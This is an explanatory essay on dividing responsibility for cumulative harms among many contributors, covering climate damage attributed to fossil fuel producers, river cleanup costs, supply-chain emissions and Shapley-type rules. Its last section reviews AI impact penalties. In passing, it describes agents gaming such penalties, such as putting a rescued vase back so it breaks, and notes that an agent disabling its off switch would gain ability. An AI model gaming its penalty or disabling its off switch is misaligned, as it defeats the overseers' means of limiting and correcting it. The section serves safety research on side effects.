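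Callahan and Mankin tested this more directly by removing hypothetical emitters of different sizes, and found that losses scale "quasilinearly" with the emitter's share of the CO2 and methane released from 1850 to 2020. This is partly because warming is nearly proportional to total CO2, and partly because they assume a straight-line relation between global warming and local heat. The damage function is curved, because emissions raise both extreme heat and average temperature, and a degree of extreme heat costs more where the average is higher. But a single company changes the average by only a few hundredths of a degree, so the curvature has little effect on the loss attributed to it. The curvature also makes leave-one-out overcount losses, which partly offsets the methane warming that leave-one-out misses.

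If damage rises in a straight line with emissions, every complete rule gives the same shares as leave-one-out. The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule would therefore divide the $28 trillion among the 111 companies in nearly the same way, provided that everybody else's emissions stayed at their actual levels. If the rules were instead dividing the damage from all human emissions, the diagonal path would start from zero emissions, and the results for the last third of emissions don't establish that the relationship is linear over that whole path.

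These findings also weaken one of Callahan and Mankin's arguments. They prefer the but-for test to charging emitters in proportion to their emissions, partly because a company's share of warming may differ from its share of the damage when the steps between them are nonlinear. Their results suggest that, for heat, the nonlinearity makes only a small difference.

The timing of emissions causes a larger difference. From 1920 to 2020, Saudi Aramco's fuel released 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon as CO2, Chevron's 14.2 billion and ExxonMobil's 13.2 billion. Dividing the losses attributed to each company by these amounts gives $123, $139 and $145 per tonne of carbon. Much of Saudi Aramco's carbon is recent and had less time to warm the planet during the thirty years studied. The comparison is rough because the losses also include methane and any emissions before 1920 in the database, but a charge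 per tonne would clearly favour ExxonMobil over Saudi Aramco.

### When to start counting

For an emitter responsible for 5 per cent of the world's emissions, the estimated loss depends heavily on when the count begins.

| Emissions counted from | Loss (trillions of dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 4.2 | 1.7–7.5 |
| 1977 | 3.3 | 1.4–5.8 |
| 1990 | 2.5 | 1.05–4.47 |

Callahan and Mankin chose 1977 because ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming dates from that year, and 1990 because a scientific consensus on climate change had formed by about then. In cost-sharing terms, the start date sets the baseline. Starting in 1990 treats the gas already in the air as background and counts only the damage that later emissions added. This lowers the loss by about 40 per cent. Judging by the group figures, changing the dividing rule would make far less difference.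 Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of date to lawyers, judges and juries.

The imaginary emitter has the same percentage of emissions in every period, but real emitters' shares change. An earlier study, *National attribution of historical climate damages* (Callahan and Mankin, 2022), applied a similar method to countries and compared start dates of 1990 and 1960. Starting in 1960 increased the damage attributed to many European countries by more than 400 per cent, but raised developing countries' figures only modestly. Part of the increase arises because the 1960 start date applied to damage as well as emissions, so losses were added up over a longer period. That affects every country, so the gap between Europe and the developing world mainly reflects who was emitting before 1990.

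### Countries' shares and the bend in the damage curve

The national study says its shares may not add up exactly to the global total because the emissions data don't assign international shipping and aviation to any country. Assigning them would not completely remove the difference, because the study's damage function is curved.

In that function, economic growth is highest at some optimum temperature and falls with the square of the distance from it. Write the loss of growth in a year as

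L = b(T − T*)²

where T is a country's average temperature, T* is the optimum and b is a constant. Suppose that one degree of warming, caused by many small emitters, has left a country 14 °C above the optimum. Its loss has risen from 13²b to 14²b, an increase of 27b. Leave-one-out charges each emitter at the present slope of the curve, which is 28b per degree, so the charges add up to 28b, about 4 per cent too much. If the country is only 2 °C above the optimum, its loss has risen from b to 4b, but the charges add up to 4b instead of 3b, an excess of one third.

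The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule would both divide the true increase in proportion to the warming each emitter caused. Switching to either would hardly change the charges for damage in the hottest countries, where losses are largest, but could change them considerably in places that are just becoming too warm.

Countries colder than the optimum temperature gain from warming. From 1990 to 2014, US emissions caused more than $1.8 trillion of losses in some countries and more than $1.8 trillion of gains in others. Callahan and Mankin refuse to subtract the gains from the losses, because extra income in Canada does not repay a loss in India. An emitter that did a great deal of harm could have a net global total close to zero, so a compensation scheme needs shares that add up for each victim separately.

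The national study's treatment of uncertainty breaks completeness in another way. It counts damage only if a statistical test can distinguish the world with a country's emissions from the world without them. It attributes $130 billion of losses to Pakistan, which released an average of 35 million tonnes of carbon a year as CO2, but none to Bolivia, which released 32 million. If a large emitter were divided into pieces that each emitted as much as Bolivia, its measured damage could therefore disappear, although the atmosphere would be the same. The 2025 study avoids this by reporting a range for each company without requiring statistical significance, because Callahan and Mankin consider significance a stricter standard than the legal one of "more likely than not".

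### The probability of a heatwave

Rare events are harder to divide among emitters than average losses because their probability can rise very steeply with temperature. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) analysed 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 and the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. They used leave-one-out only to calculate how much each producer's CO2 and methane had warmed the planet, using the climate model OSCAR. By 2023 the producers together had caused 0.67 °C of the total warming of about 1.30 °C.

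Attributing a heatwave's intensity to individual producers is straightforward, because in the statistical model intensity rises linearly with global temperature. Climate change made the typical heatwave of 2010–2019 hotter by 1.68 °C. The 14 largest producers account for 0.47 °C of this and the other 166 for 0.38 °C.

For probability, Quilcaille and colleagues average leave-one-out and one-alone, the shortcut to the Shapley value that Wheatley tested. If P(G) is the probability of the heatwave at global warming G, the share of producer i is

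½[P(G) − P(G − gᵢ)] + ½[P(G₀ + gᵢ) − P(G₀)]

where gᵢ is the warming the producer caused and G₀ is what remains without any of the contributions. Quilcaille and colleagues checked that the shares, together with those of the other causes and the preindustrial probability, reproduced the total. They did so within the uncertainty for 213 of 214 heatwaves, and the team dropped the exception, a heatwave in Cyprus in 2022.

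The shortcut is less reliable here than it was for Wheatley's temperatures. For a small producer, it in effect averages the slope of the probability curve at its two ends, as Dunker's two-point estimate did for ozone, with large errors. If probability rose from zero with the cube of warming, the shares of many small producers would add up to 1.5 times the total. If all other causes were treated as one party responsible for half the warming, the shares would still exceed the total by 25 per cent. A sum with such an error can still pass the team's check if the uncertainty is wide enough. Scientific American reported that uncertainties remain high in many cases because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

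Quilcaille and colleagues used an average because they found no exact way to split the probability into so many terms, but the Aumann–Shapley rule provides one. In the study's model, the probability depends on emissions only through global temperature, so the rule divides the rise in probability in proportion to the warming each producer caused.

In the study, emissions from the former Soviet Union, the largest of the 180 producers, made 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the preindustrial climate. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms* gives the figure for Saudi Aramco as 51, and emissions from even the smallest producer, Elgaugol, had this effect on 16 heatwaves.

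Such multiples are large because the preindustrial probability is so small. If warming raised the yearly chance of a heatwave from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, a producer assigned 1 per cent of the rise would account for a chance of 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the original chance. Quilcaille and colleagues infer that such a producer's emissions alone would have made the heatwave possible, but this does not follow from an averaged share, because half of the average comes from a scenario in which everyone else emits too. If each equal increment of warming multiplied the chance by the same factor, a producer that caused 1 per cent of the warming would, on its own, have raised the chance by only about 15 per cent.

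### Doubts about the damage function

The dollar figures depend on the damage function, and economists disagree about whether anyone can estimate one reliably. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke attacks the practice of comparing income with temperature across many regions and years and treating the resulting coefficient as the damage that heat causes. He draws on a critique that replicated three prominent papers of this kind, and he argues that the remaining literature has the same flaws as a retracted paper by Kotz and colleagues. Callahan and Mankin cite Kotz's work but take their damage function from their own earlier research, which uses the kind of method Pielke criticises.

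Callahan and Mankin defend their method by arguing that their equation removes permanent differences between regions and shocks that hit the whole world in the same year. This leaves mostly the effect of unusually hot or cool years, which should not depend on a region's geography or history. In the national study, they also tried an equation with delayed effects and one in which rich and poor countries respond differently, and found the results generally robust. These checks are reasonable within the approach, but they can't resolve objections to the approach itself.

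The dispute affects the total loss much more than each company's share of it. For each of the five largest companies, the 90 per cent range runs from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the central estimate, and the range for all 111 companies together is similar. This suggests that most of the uncertainty raises or lowers the losses attributed to every company by about the same proportion. If heat did half as much damage as Callahan and Mankin estimate, the loss attributed to Chevron would fall to about $1 trillion but would still be 7 per cent of the producers' total.

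### Fuel that customers burned

One objection to charging producers for the fuel they sold is that drivers, airlines and power stations chose to burn it and benefited from doing so. Leave-one-out cannot settle who should pay. A tonne of CO2 from a car would not have been emitted without both the fuel producer and the driver, so the method attributes the whole tonne to each. The Shapley value would attribute half to each, and economists have developed other rules for dividing emissions along a supply chain.

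Callahan and Mankin's studies attribute the same emissions to different parties. Emissions from petrol that Chevron sold in the United States count towards Chevron in the 2025 study and towards the United States in the national one. Adding the damage attributed to companies to the damage attributed to countries would therefore count much of it twice. In the national study, Callahan and Mankin also tried assigning emissions to the countries that consume the final goods, which lowered the damage attributed to China by 9 per cent and to Russia by 15 per cent, and raised that of some European countries by 10 to 20 per cent.

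A producer might also object that if it had never drilled, a competitor would have sold the same customers a similar amount of oil. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil trade constant, so their model leaves out this substitution. They point out that a world without a company's emissions could still include its oil, because the company could have prevented or removed the emissions. This makes the counterfactual coherent, but a court that asks what would have happened if the company had not drilled would need an economic model as well as a climate model.

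The $1.98 trillion for Chevron also does not subtract the benefits of the energy. Callahan and Mankin accept that fossil fuels have produced immense prosperity, but reply that customers have already paid the companies handsomely for it and that the worst losses fall on people who benefited least. They compare the companies to a drug manufacturer, which cannot excuse a failure to warn of side effects by pointing to the patients it cured. Quilcaille and colleagues make a more modest case for including customers' emissions, following established corporate accounting standards and leaving room for other ways of allocating responsibility.

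### Proportional shares in law

Legislators have preferred a simpler rule. New York's Climate Change Superfund Act of 2024 set a total of $75 billion, to be paid over 25 years. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026), each company responsible for more than one billion tons of greenhouse gases from 2000 to 2024 would have owed a share proportional to its emissions. Calculating the shares would not have required a climate model or damage function.

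The total is fixed, so the late start date would only have shifted the burden from companies that emitted mostly before 2000 to those that emitted mostly afterwards. Proportional division has splitting invariance among the companies that pay, but the threshold removes this property. Two independent companies with 0.9 billion tons each would owe nothing, while a single company with 1.8 billion tons would owe a full share.

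New York's climate superfund law is not in force. One federal judge struck it down on 31 August 2026, and a second permanently blocked its enforcement on 23 September, as Jones (2026) reports in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*. Both rulings concerned the state's authority over emissions that federal law governs, and neither depended on how the state divided the costs. Vermont passed the first climate superfund law in May 2024, and the challenge to that law is still undecided. In October 2026, Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026) described the New York rulings as a sign of how the Vermont challenge might end.

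Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house lies below a glacial lake, sued the energy company RWE in Germany for part of the cost of flood protection. He originally asked for 0.47 per cent of the cost, to match RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim and did not allow a further appeal. It judged the risk of a flood reaching his house to be too low, at about 1 per cent over 30 years. However, the court accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for protection in proportion to its emissions.

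## Polluted rivers and supply chains

Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever a company releases it. Waste in a river travels only downstream, so only towns on a given stretch or upstream of it can have polluted it. *Sharing a polluted river* (Ni and Wang, 2007) treats the cleanup of a river as a cost-sharing problem among regions in a line, numbered from the source to the mouth. An agency announces the cost of cleaning each region's stretch, and the regions have to divide the total without knowing how much waste each discharged.

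Ni and Wang proposed two rules, each derived from a doctrine in disputes over international rivers. Local Responsibility Sharing makes each region pay for its own stretch. It derives from absolute territorial sovereignty, which gives a country full control of the river within its borders. Upstream Equal Sharing splits the cost of each stretch equally among the region there and all the regions upstream. It derives from unlimited territorial integrity, which forbids a country to alter the river to a neighbour's disadvantage.

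Suppose three stretches cost 6, 3 and 3 to clean. Local Responsibility Sharing charges the regions 6, 3 and 3. Under Upstream Equal Sharing, region 1 pays for all of its own stretch, half of the second and a third of the last, or 6 + 1.5 + 1 = 8.5. Region 2 pays 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and region 3 pays 1.

In *Sharing a polluted river network*, Dong, Ni and Wang (2012) extended the model to rivers with tributaries and added a rule that favours upstream regions. They argue that a doctrine that gives downstream regions generous rights to the water should also make them partly responsible for keeping it clean. Their rule, Downstream Equal Sharing, splits the cost of each stretch equally among the region there and all the regions below it. It charges the three regions 2, 3.5 and 6.5, so region 3's bill can range from 1 to 6.5 depending on the doctrine and how one reads it.

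### One formula and three games

All three rules are Shapley values. They differ only in the input to the Shapley formula, which is the cost that each possible group of regions would be liable for. The table shows each region's liability on its own and the resulting shares.

| Rule | Region 1 alone | Region 2 alone | Region 3 alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Responsibility Sharing | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6, 3, 3 |
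| Upstream Equal Sharing | 12 | 6 | 3 | 8.5, 2.5, 1 |
| Downstream Equal Sharing | 6 | 9 | 12 | 2, 3.5, 6.5 |

In the game behind Upstream Equal Sharing, a group is liable for the costs of its members' stretches and all stretches downstream, with each stretch counted once. Whichever of the three regions joins the group first therefore adds the 3 units for the last stretch. If the regions join in random order, each is equally likely to be first, so each pays 1. By the same reasoning, regions 1 and 2 split the cost of the second stretch equally.

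The Shapley formula doesn't determine which game is the right one, so region 1 and region 3 could each present a court with a different bill and correctly call it the Shapley value. The axioms don't settle this either. Dong and colleagues prove that each rule is the only one that satisfies a particular set of axioms, but the sets for Upstream and Downstream Equal Sharing differ in the direction of responsibility along the river. The set for Upstream Equal Sharing requires that a region's share not depend on costs above it, and the set for Downstream Equal Sharing requires that it not depend on costs below it. A region that rejects the doctrine behind a rule would also reject the corresponding axiom.

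Whether cleaning costs depend on the amount of waste can help narrow the choice. The game behind Upstream Equal Sharing assumes that any one region's waste makes a full clean-up necessary in every stretch below. That is reasonable if each stretch needs a treatment plant that costs the same however dirty the water is. Leave-one-out would then charge regions 2 and 3 nothing, because region 1's waste would make all the plants necessary anyway. But if cleaning costs rise with the amount of waste, the game greatly exaggerates a small polluter's liability.

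Dong and colleagues applied their rules to Baiyangdian Lake in northern China, where a project begun in 2008 paid for 13 wastewater treatment plants upstream and for work around the lake. The work around the lake cost about $56 million. Upstream Equal Sharing divides this equally among the 13 upstream places and the lake community, so the lake community pays $4 million. Yet they quote an estimate that about half of the pollution comes from the more than 200,000 people who live in and around the lake's wetlands. Under Downstream Equal Sharing, the lake community pays the full $56 million and part of the cost of the upstream plants. Dong and colleagues present the two rules as extremes for policymakers to balance, and suggest weighting the shares by measures such as emissions or population.

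### Estimating how much waste flows on

In *Sharing the costs of cleaning a river*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gómez-Rúa and Molis (2015) object that an equal split is fair only if every region put the same amount of waste into the stretch. They show that the cleaning costs contain some information about how much waste each region discharged. Their model assumes that the cost of cleaning a stretch equals the amount of waste in it, and that the same fraction t of the waste in each stretch flows on to the next, except in the last stretch, where all the waste stays.

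With costs of 6, 3 and 3, if 6 units of region 1's waste stayed in its own stretch, it must have discharged 6/(1 − t) units. The rest flowed into the second stretch, where 6t units stayed. That stretch contains only 3 units, so t cannot be more than one half. If t = 0, each region polluted only its own stretch, and the fair charges are 6, 3 and 3. If t = ½, region 1 discharged all the waste in the river and should pay all 12.

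The Upstream Responsibility rule that Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues propose uses the middle of the range of possible rates, here t = ¼. At that rate, region 1 is responsible for 1.5 of the 3 units in the second stretch and 0.5 of the 3 in the last. It pays 8 in total, and the other two regions pay 2 each. Using the middle rate is a choice, and averaging region 1's charge over all the possible rates instead would give about 8.3. The same three economists compared expected and median responsibility in a 2020 sequel.

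Another river, with costs of 10, 16, 8 and 24, shows that Upstream Equal Sharing can contradict the evidence. The third stretch contains half as much waste as the second, so at most half of the waste flows on. Region 1 can then account for at most 5 of the 16 units in the second stretch, so region 2 is responsible for at least 11, but Upstream Equal Sharing charges it only 8 for that stretch. The two rules differ most at the mouth of the river, where region 4 pays 6 under Upstream Equal Sharing and about 21.3 under the Upstream Responsibility rule.

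If the agency knew t, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule would all charge each region for the waste it discharged, because cost is proportional to waste in this model. The inference from costs to waste is the weak point. If the third stretch were cheap to clean only because its banks are easy to reach, the calculation would underestimate the waste that had flowed into it. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues also assume a constant t, and suggest dividing a river into separate problems where the terrain changes.

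### Emissions along a supply chain

*A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains* (Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson, 2018) applies this kind of analysis to a chain of firms, again with three principles of responsibility and the Shapley value. Companies call their direct emissions Scope 1 and most of the indirect emissions in their supply chains Scope 3. Suppose a steel mill emits 6 tonnes of CO2 in making the steel for a car, the car factory emits 3 and the dealer emits 3. If each firm takes responsibility for its own emissions and those of all its suppliers, the mill reports 6 tonnes, the factory 9 and the dealer 12. The reports add up to 27 tonnes, although the chain emitted 12.

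This kind of double counting reflects the fact that firms share control over the same emissions. The mill can install a cleaner furnace, and the factory can design a car that needs less steel. *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* therefore breaks a supply chain's footprint down into processes and allows any combination of firms to influence each one.

Gopalakrishnan, Granot and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains*, use the Shapley value to divide the footprint into shares that add up to the total. If a group of firms is liable for every tonne that at least one member is responsible for, the Shapley value splits each tonne equally among the firms responsible for it. In the example, all three firms share the mill's 6 tonnes, the factory and the dealer share the factory's 3, and the dealer bears its own 3. The mill's share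 is therefore 2 tonnes, the factory's 3.5 and the dealer's 6.5, the same as under Downstream Equal Sharing. Callahan and Mankin's calculation for fossil fuel producers works in the opposite direction, charging suppliers for their customers' emissions.

The same arithmetic was once used to divide the cost of runways in "airport games", where the aircraft that need a section of runway split its cost equally. *The Shapley Value for Upstream Responsibility Games* (Radványi, 2018) extends two sets of axioms for the Shapley value from airport games to tree-shaped supply chains.

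### What a shared tonne does to incentives

When several firms share responsibility for a tonne of emissions, each gets only part of the reward for avoiding it. Suppose a carbon tax of $90 per tonne equals the damage a tonne does. If the three firms share the mill's emissions equally, each saves $30 when those emissions fall by a tonne. The factory would then refuse a redesign that costs $60 per tonne avoided, although society would gain $30 per tonne from it. Charging every firm the full $90 would correct this, but the firms would pay tax on 27 tonnes instead of 12. The extra tax could make a worthwhile business unprofitable unless the regulator refunded it in a way that did not depend on emissions.

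No division that adds up to the footprint can give all three firms the full incentive to cut emissions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that, when only the firms know what those cuts would cost them, the Shapley value minimises the largest possible gap between actual pollution and the socially best level, among all divisions that add up to the footprint.

The example suggests why. A regulator could give the mill 80 per cent of the responsibility for its tonnes and the other two firms 10 per cent each. This works well if the mill has the cheapest way to cut emissions. If the factory has it instead, the factory saves only $9 per tonne and will do almost nothing. An equal split guarantees that whichever firm has the cheapest option saves at least $30 per tonne. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a regulator with good information about costs may do better with unequal shares.

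Some of the same researchers chose a different rule for another problem. *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* considers a Canadian policy of counting upstream emissions when the government assesses a fossil fuel project. The government could reject a project whose attributed emissions exceed a threshold, or make the firm offset them. If the government attributes an oil field's full emissions to each of several projects, it might reject projects that it would accept if it divided those emissions among them.

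For this case they propose the nucleolus, which compares the emissions assigned to each group of firms with the emissions that group would be liable for on its own. It makes the smallest saving of any group as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the car example, the nucleolus gives shares of 3, 3 and 6, and every group saves at least 3 tonnes. Under the Shapley value, the factory and the dealer together save only 2 tonnes, because they are assigned 10 of the 12 they would be liable for on their own. Gopalakrishnan, in *Essays on sustainable operations management*, reports that the nucleolus avoids the distortions of double counting and can guarantee firms a minimum incentive to adopt cleaner technology. A regulator therefore has a reasonable argument for either division, depending on whether uncertainty about abatement costs or the treatment of groups matters more.

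### Where the chain ends

Both rules require a list of the firms responsible for each tonne. GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* argues that such lists have no natural end, because chains of influence can always be extended, and that each added party further dilutes accountability.

Suppose a leasing company buys the car from the dealer and emits nothing itself. If it shares responsibility for all upstream emissions, the Shapley shares become 1.5 for the mill, 2.5 for the factory, 4 for the dealer and 4 for the leasing company, which now bears a third of the footprint. The mill's reward for cutting a tonne of its own emissions falls from $30 to $22.50, even though the mill operates as before.

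Firms could also exploit the list. If the factory and the dealer merged, their combined share in the original chain would fall from 10 to 9 and the mill's would rise from 2 to 3. This is another failure of splitting invariance, and an ordinary business decision can cause it.

Counting only direct emissions would avoid these problems but create another, since a firm could lower its total by outsourcing the dirtiest parts of its production. Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang (2025), in *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, argue that regulators need rules for Scope 1 and Scope 3 that complement each other. They find that allocating Scope 3 emissions to individual firms strengthens discipline, especially when the allocation is reliable. Discounting indirect emissions would be a compromise. Van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska (2025), in *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions*,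 calculate countries' upstream and downstream responsibility for several values of the discount, but someone would still have to choose which value to use.

### When each party chooses where the harm goes next

Emissions accumulate along a supply chain whatever route the goods take, but sometimes each party chooses who is harmed next. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that suffers a shock and must cancel one of its contracts. The firm that loses that contract must then cancel one of its own, and so on to the end of the chain.

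Suppose the first firm can cancel either of two contracts. Cancelling the first causes a single loss of 1.1, while cancelling the second causes a loss of 1 that sets off nine more losses of 1. If the firm pays only for the loss it causes directly, it cancels the second, and the total loss is 10 instead of 1.1. With longer chains, the extra loss could grow without limit. Local Responsibility Sharing has a similar weakness, because a region pays nothing for waste that flows past its border.

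Gudmundsson and colleagues require that the firms' choices always lead to the smallest total loss, that payments depend only on losses that actually occur, and that no pair of firms gains when one of them deviates. The only rules that meet these requirements and a condition on scale charge each firm a fixed fraction of the total loss. If the first firm's fraction is a quarter, it pays 2.5 for the long chain and 0.275 for the short one, so it chooses the short one.

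The fractions depend on the network, not on what happened, so a firm may have to pay for a chain of cancellations that never reached it. Gudmundsson and colleagues suggest basing the fractions on how many of the possible paths each firm lies on, and prove that this gives the Shapley value of a game that counts paths. Their fractions guide decisions but would be poor evidence of how much of a loss any one firm caused.

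### Electricity users and the Aumann–Shapley rule

Responsibility for an electricity grid's emissions also overlaps. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* assigns consumers a share of it because their demand ultimately drives generation. Because consumption is a quantity, the Aumann–Shapley rule is a natural candidate for dividing that share among them.

Suppose user A needs 30 units of electricity and user B needs 10. Wind supplies the first 10 units without emissions, and coal supplies the other 30 at one tonne per unit. Alone, A would cause 20 tonnes and B none, so the Shapley value charges A 25 tonnes and B 5. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, both users' demands rise together in proportion from zero. Wind covers the first quarter of the rise and coal the rest, so the rule charges each unit the grid's average emissions of 0.75 tonnes, which gives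 A 22.5 tonnes and B 7.5.

Engineers have applied the Aumann–Shapley rule by name to related problems. *Efficient Methods for Approximating the Shapley Value for Asset Sharing* (2023) cites a 2018 study that applies it to energy losses in distribution networks, and another that applies it to both losses and emission reductions. Dividing a reduction means sharing out credit, which differs from charging users for the emissions they cause. For losses in a single wire, the Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule give nearly the same shares, because the loss rises roughly with the square of the current and both rules divide a squared total in the same way.

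The grid average is also right only when a unit of electricity causes the same emissions wherever it is used. If no wind power can reach B, all of B's 10 units come from coal, while A uses the wind power and 20 units of coal power. The Aumann–Shapley rule then attributes 20 tonnes to A and 10 to B, because it follows the marginal effect of each user's demand separately. Using the average of 0.75 tonnes per unit for both users would attribute only 7.5 tonnes to B.

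## A penalty for an AI agent's share of a cumulative effect

Suppose an AI agent runs one of several factories on a lake. The agent learns from a reward function, which scores its behaviour, and the designer has probably written that function with the factory's output in mind. Nobody can list everything else that the agent should leave alone. An impact penalty is meant to fill this gap by subtracting a charge for changing the environment. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's overall goal as

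U = u − μR

where u is success at the task, R is the agent's impact on the world and μ sets how much impact matters. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on.

### Measuring change against a baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of a penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the penalty covers every lasting change, whoever caused it. In the paper's example, a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking it off the belt before the customer eats it.

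The inaction baseline corrects this by using the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The customer would eat the dish either way, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline creates a new problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase about to fall off a belt. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so after collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

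*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it later. To catch delayed effects, the designer can add rollouts, which simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more.

To measure deviation, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability:

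d = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to another state x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. If breaking a vase puts 40 of 100 states out of reach and changes nothing else, the penalty is 0.4. The penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, whereas a penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same in both cases.

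Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces reachable states with goals the agent might pursue. The penalty for an action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from then on if it pursued goal i. The designer divides this sum by a scaling factor and multiplies it by a weight λ before subtracting it from the reward. Gains in ability count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

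Later work has kept this structure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that research on side effects typically uses a baseline, often inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the goals with scores from a group of overseers.

Researchers still disagree about which kind of inaction to use. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, return to a baseline of inaction from the start. In their example, an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and then has no further reason to close it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact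 Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline prevents harmful undoing while allowing useful undoing. They also point out that inaction is a poor standard of safety for an agent driving a car on a motorway.

### When others also cause the change

An inaction baseline removes the agent, or one of its actions, and keeps everyone else, so the penalty is a form of leave-one-out. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat bad outcomes that happen by default as outcomes the agent did not cause. This makes sense for the sushi, which the customer would have eaten anyway, but it works badly when several parties cause an outcome together.

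Suppose ten agents each discharge 1 unit of waste into the lake, and the fish die if the total exceeds 8 units. Any nine of the agents would have killed the fish, so no agent is penalized. If the threshold is 9.5 units instead, removing any one agent would have saved the fish, so each agent is penalized for the whole loss. The Aumann–Shapley rule would assign each agent a tenth of the loss in both cases, provided the designer smoothed the threshold slightly so that marginal effects exist.

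Armstrong and Levinstein give a similar example, in which an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. They think the breakfast should not count as high impact, because any number of small things could have changed the result. They propose counting only effects that someone could have predicted. Cost sharing would instead divide the result among the votes. If the winner needed 501 votes and got exactly 501, leave-one-out attributes the whole result to each of those votes, while the Aumann–Shapley rule attributes 1/501 of it to each.

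Little of the research on side effects deals with joint causes. *Be Considerate* (2021) takes other agents into account, but as possible victims. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, come closest to a cost-sharing rule. They study robots that do no harm alone but, for instance, block a warehouse corridor when several of them carry large shelves through it together. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty H and divides it among the robots:

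shareᵢ = H · bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ, with bᵢ = ½(H_max + dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the amount by which robot i alone could have reduced the penalty, and H_max is the largest penalty possible. dᵢ resembles the robot's leave-one-out share. The full formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The shares add up to H, so the method satisfies completeness.

However, adding H_max to every robot's score pulls the shares towards equality. Suppose the penalty is at its maximum, and one of two robots could have removed all of it while the other could have removed none. Their scores are H_max and ½H_max, so the second robot still receives a third of the penalty. The formula therefore violates the dummy axiom.

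In a test with two real robots, this approach reduced the proportion of harmful states from about 40 per cent to 10 per cent, while a method based on leave-one-out reduced it only to 39 per cent. The successful version also used machine learning to extend the penalties to new situations, so the dividing rule may not account for all of the improvement. In simulations, though, the rule did better than leave-one-out even without that addition.

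The harm that Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulate grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, because an eleventh robot adds little harm in a corridor that ten already block. If the harm from N robots is ln(N + 1), ten robots do 2.40 units of harm, but their leave-one-out shares add up to only 0.95. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject the Shapley value for such problems because it takes too much computation with a few hundred agents, and do not consider the Aumann–Shapley rule.

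A search of research preprints found no impact penalty that uses the Aumann–Shapley rule. The search did not cover blogs and forums, where researchers also discuss impact penalties.

### The same rules elsewhere in AI

The Aumann–Shapley rule is nevertheless familiar in machine learning under another name. Sundararajan, one of the two researchers behind the import-bill example, proposed integrated gradients with Taly and Yan in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method divides a neural network's output, such as its confidence that a photograph shows a dog, among the inputs:

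shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

F is the network, x is the actual input and x′ is a baseline input, often a black image. This is the Aumann–Shapley formula with pixels in place of polluters. With a black baseline, the whole image brightens gradually along the formula's diagonal path.

Both the baseline and the path have caused disputes. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets no share even if the network's classification of the dog depends on its black nose. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee discussed this problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) and compared alternatives such as blurred images and averages over many baselines. An impact penalty measured from last year's discharge would likewise be zero for an agent that kept discharging the same amount.

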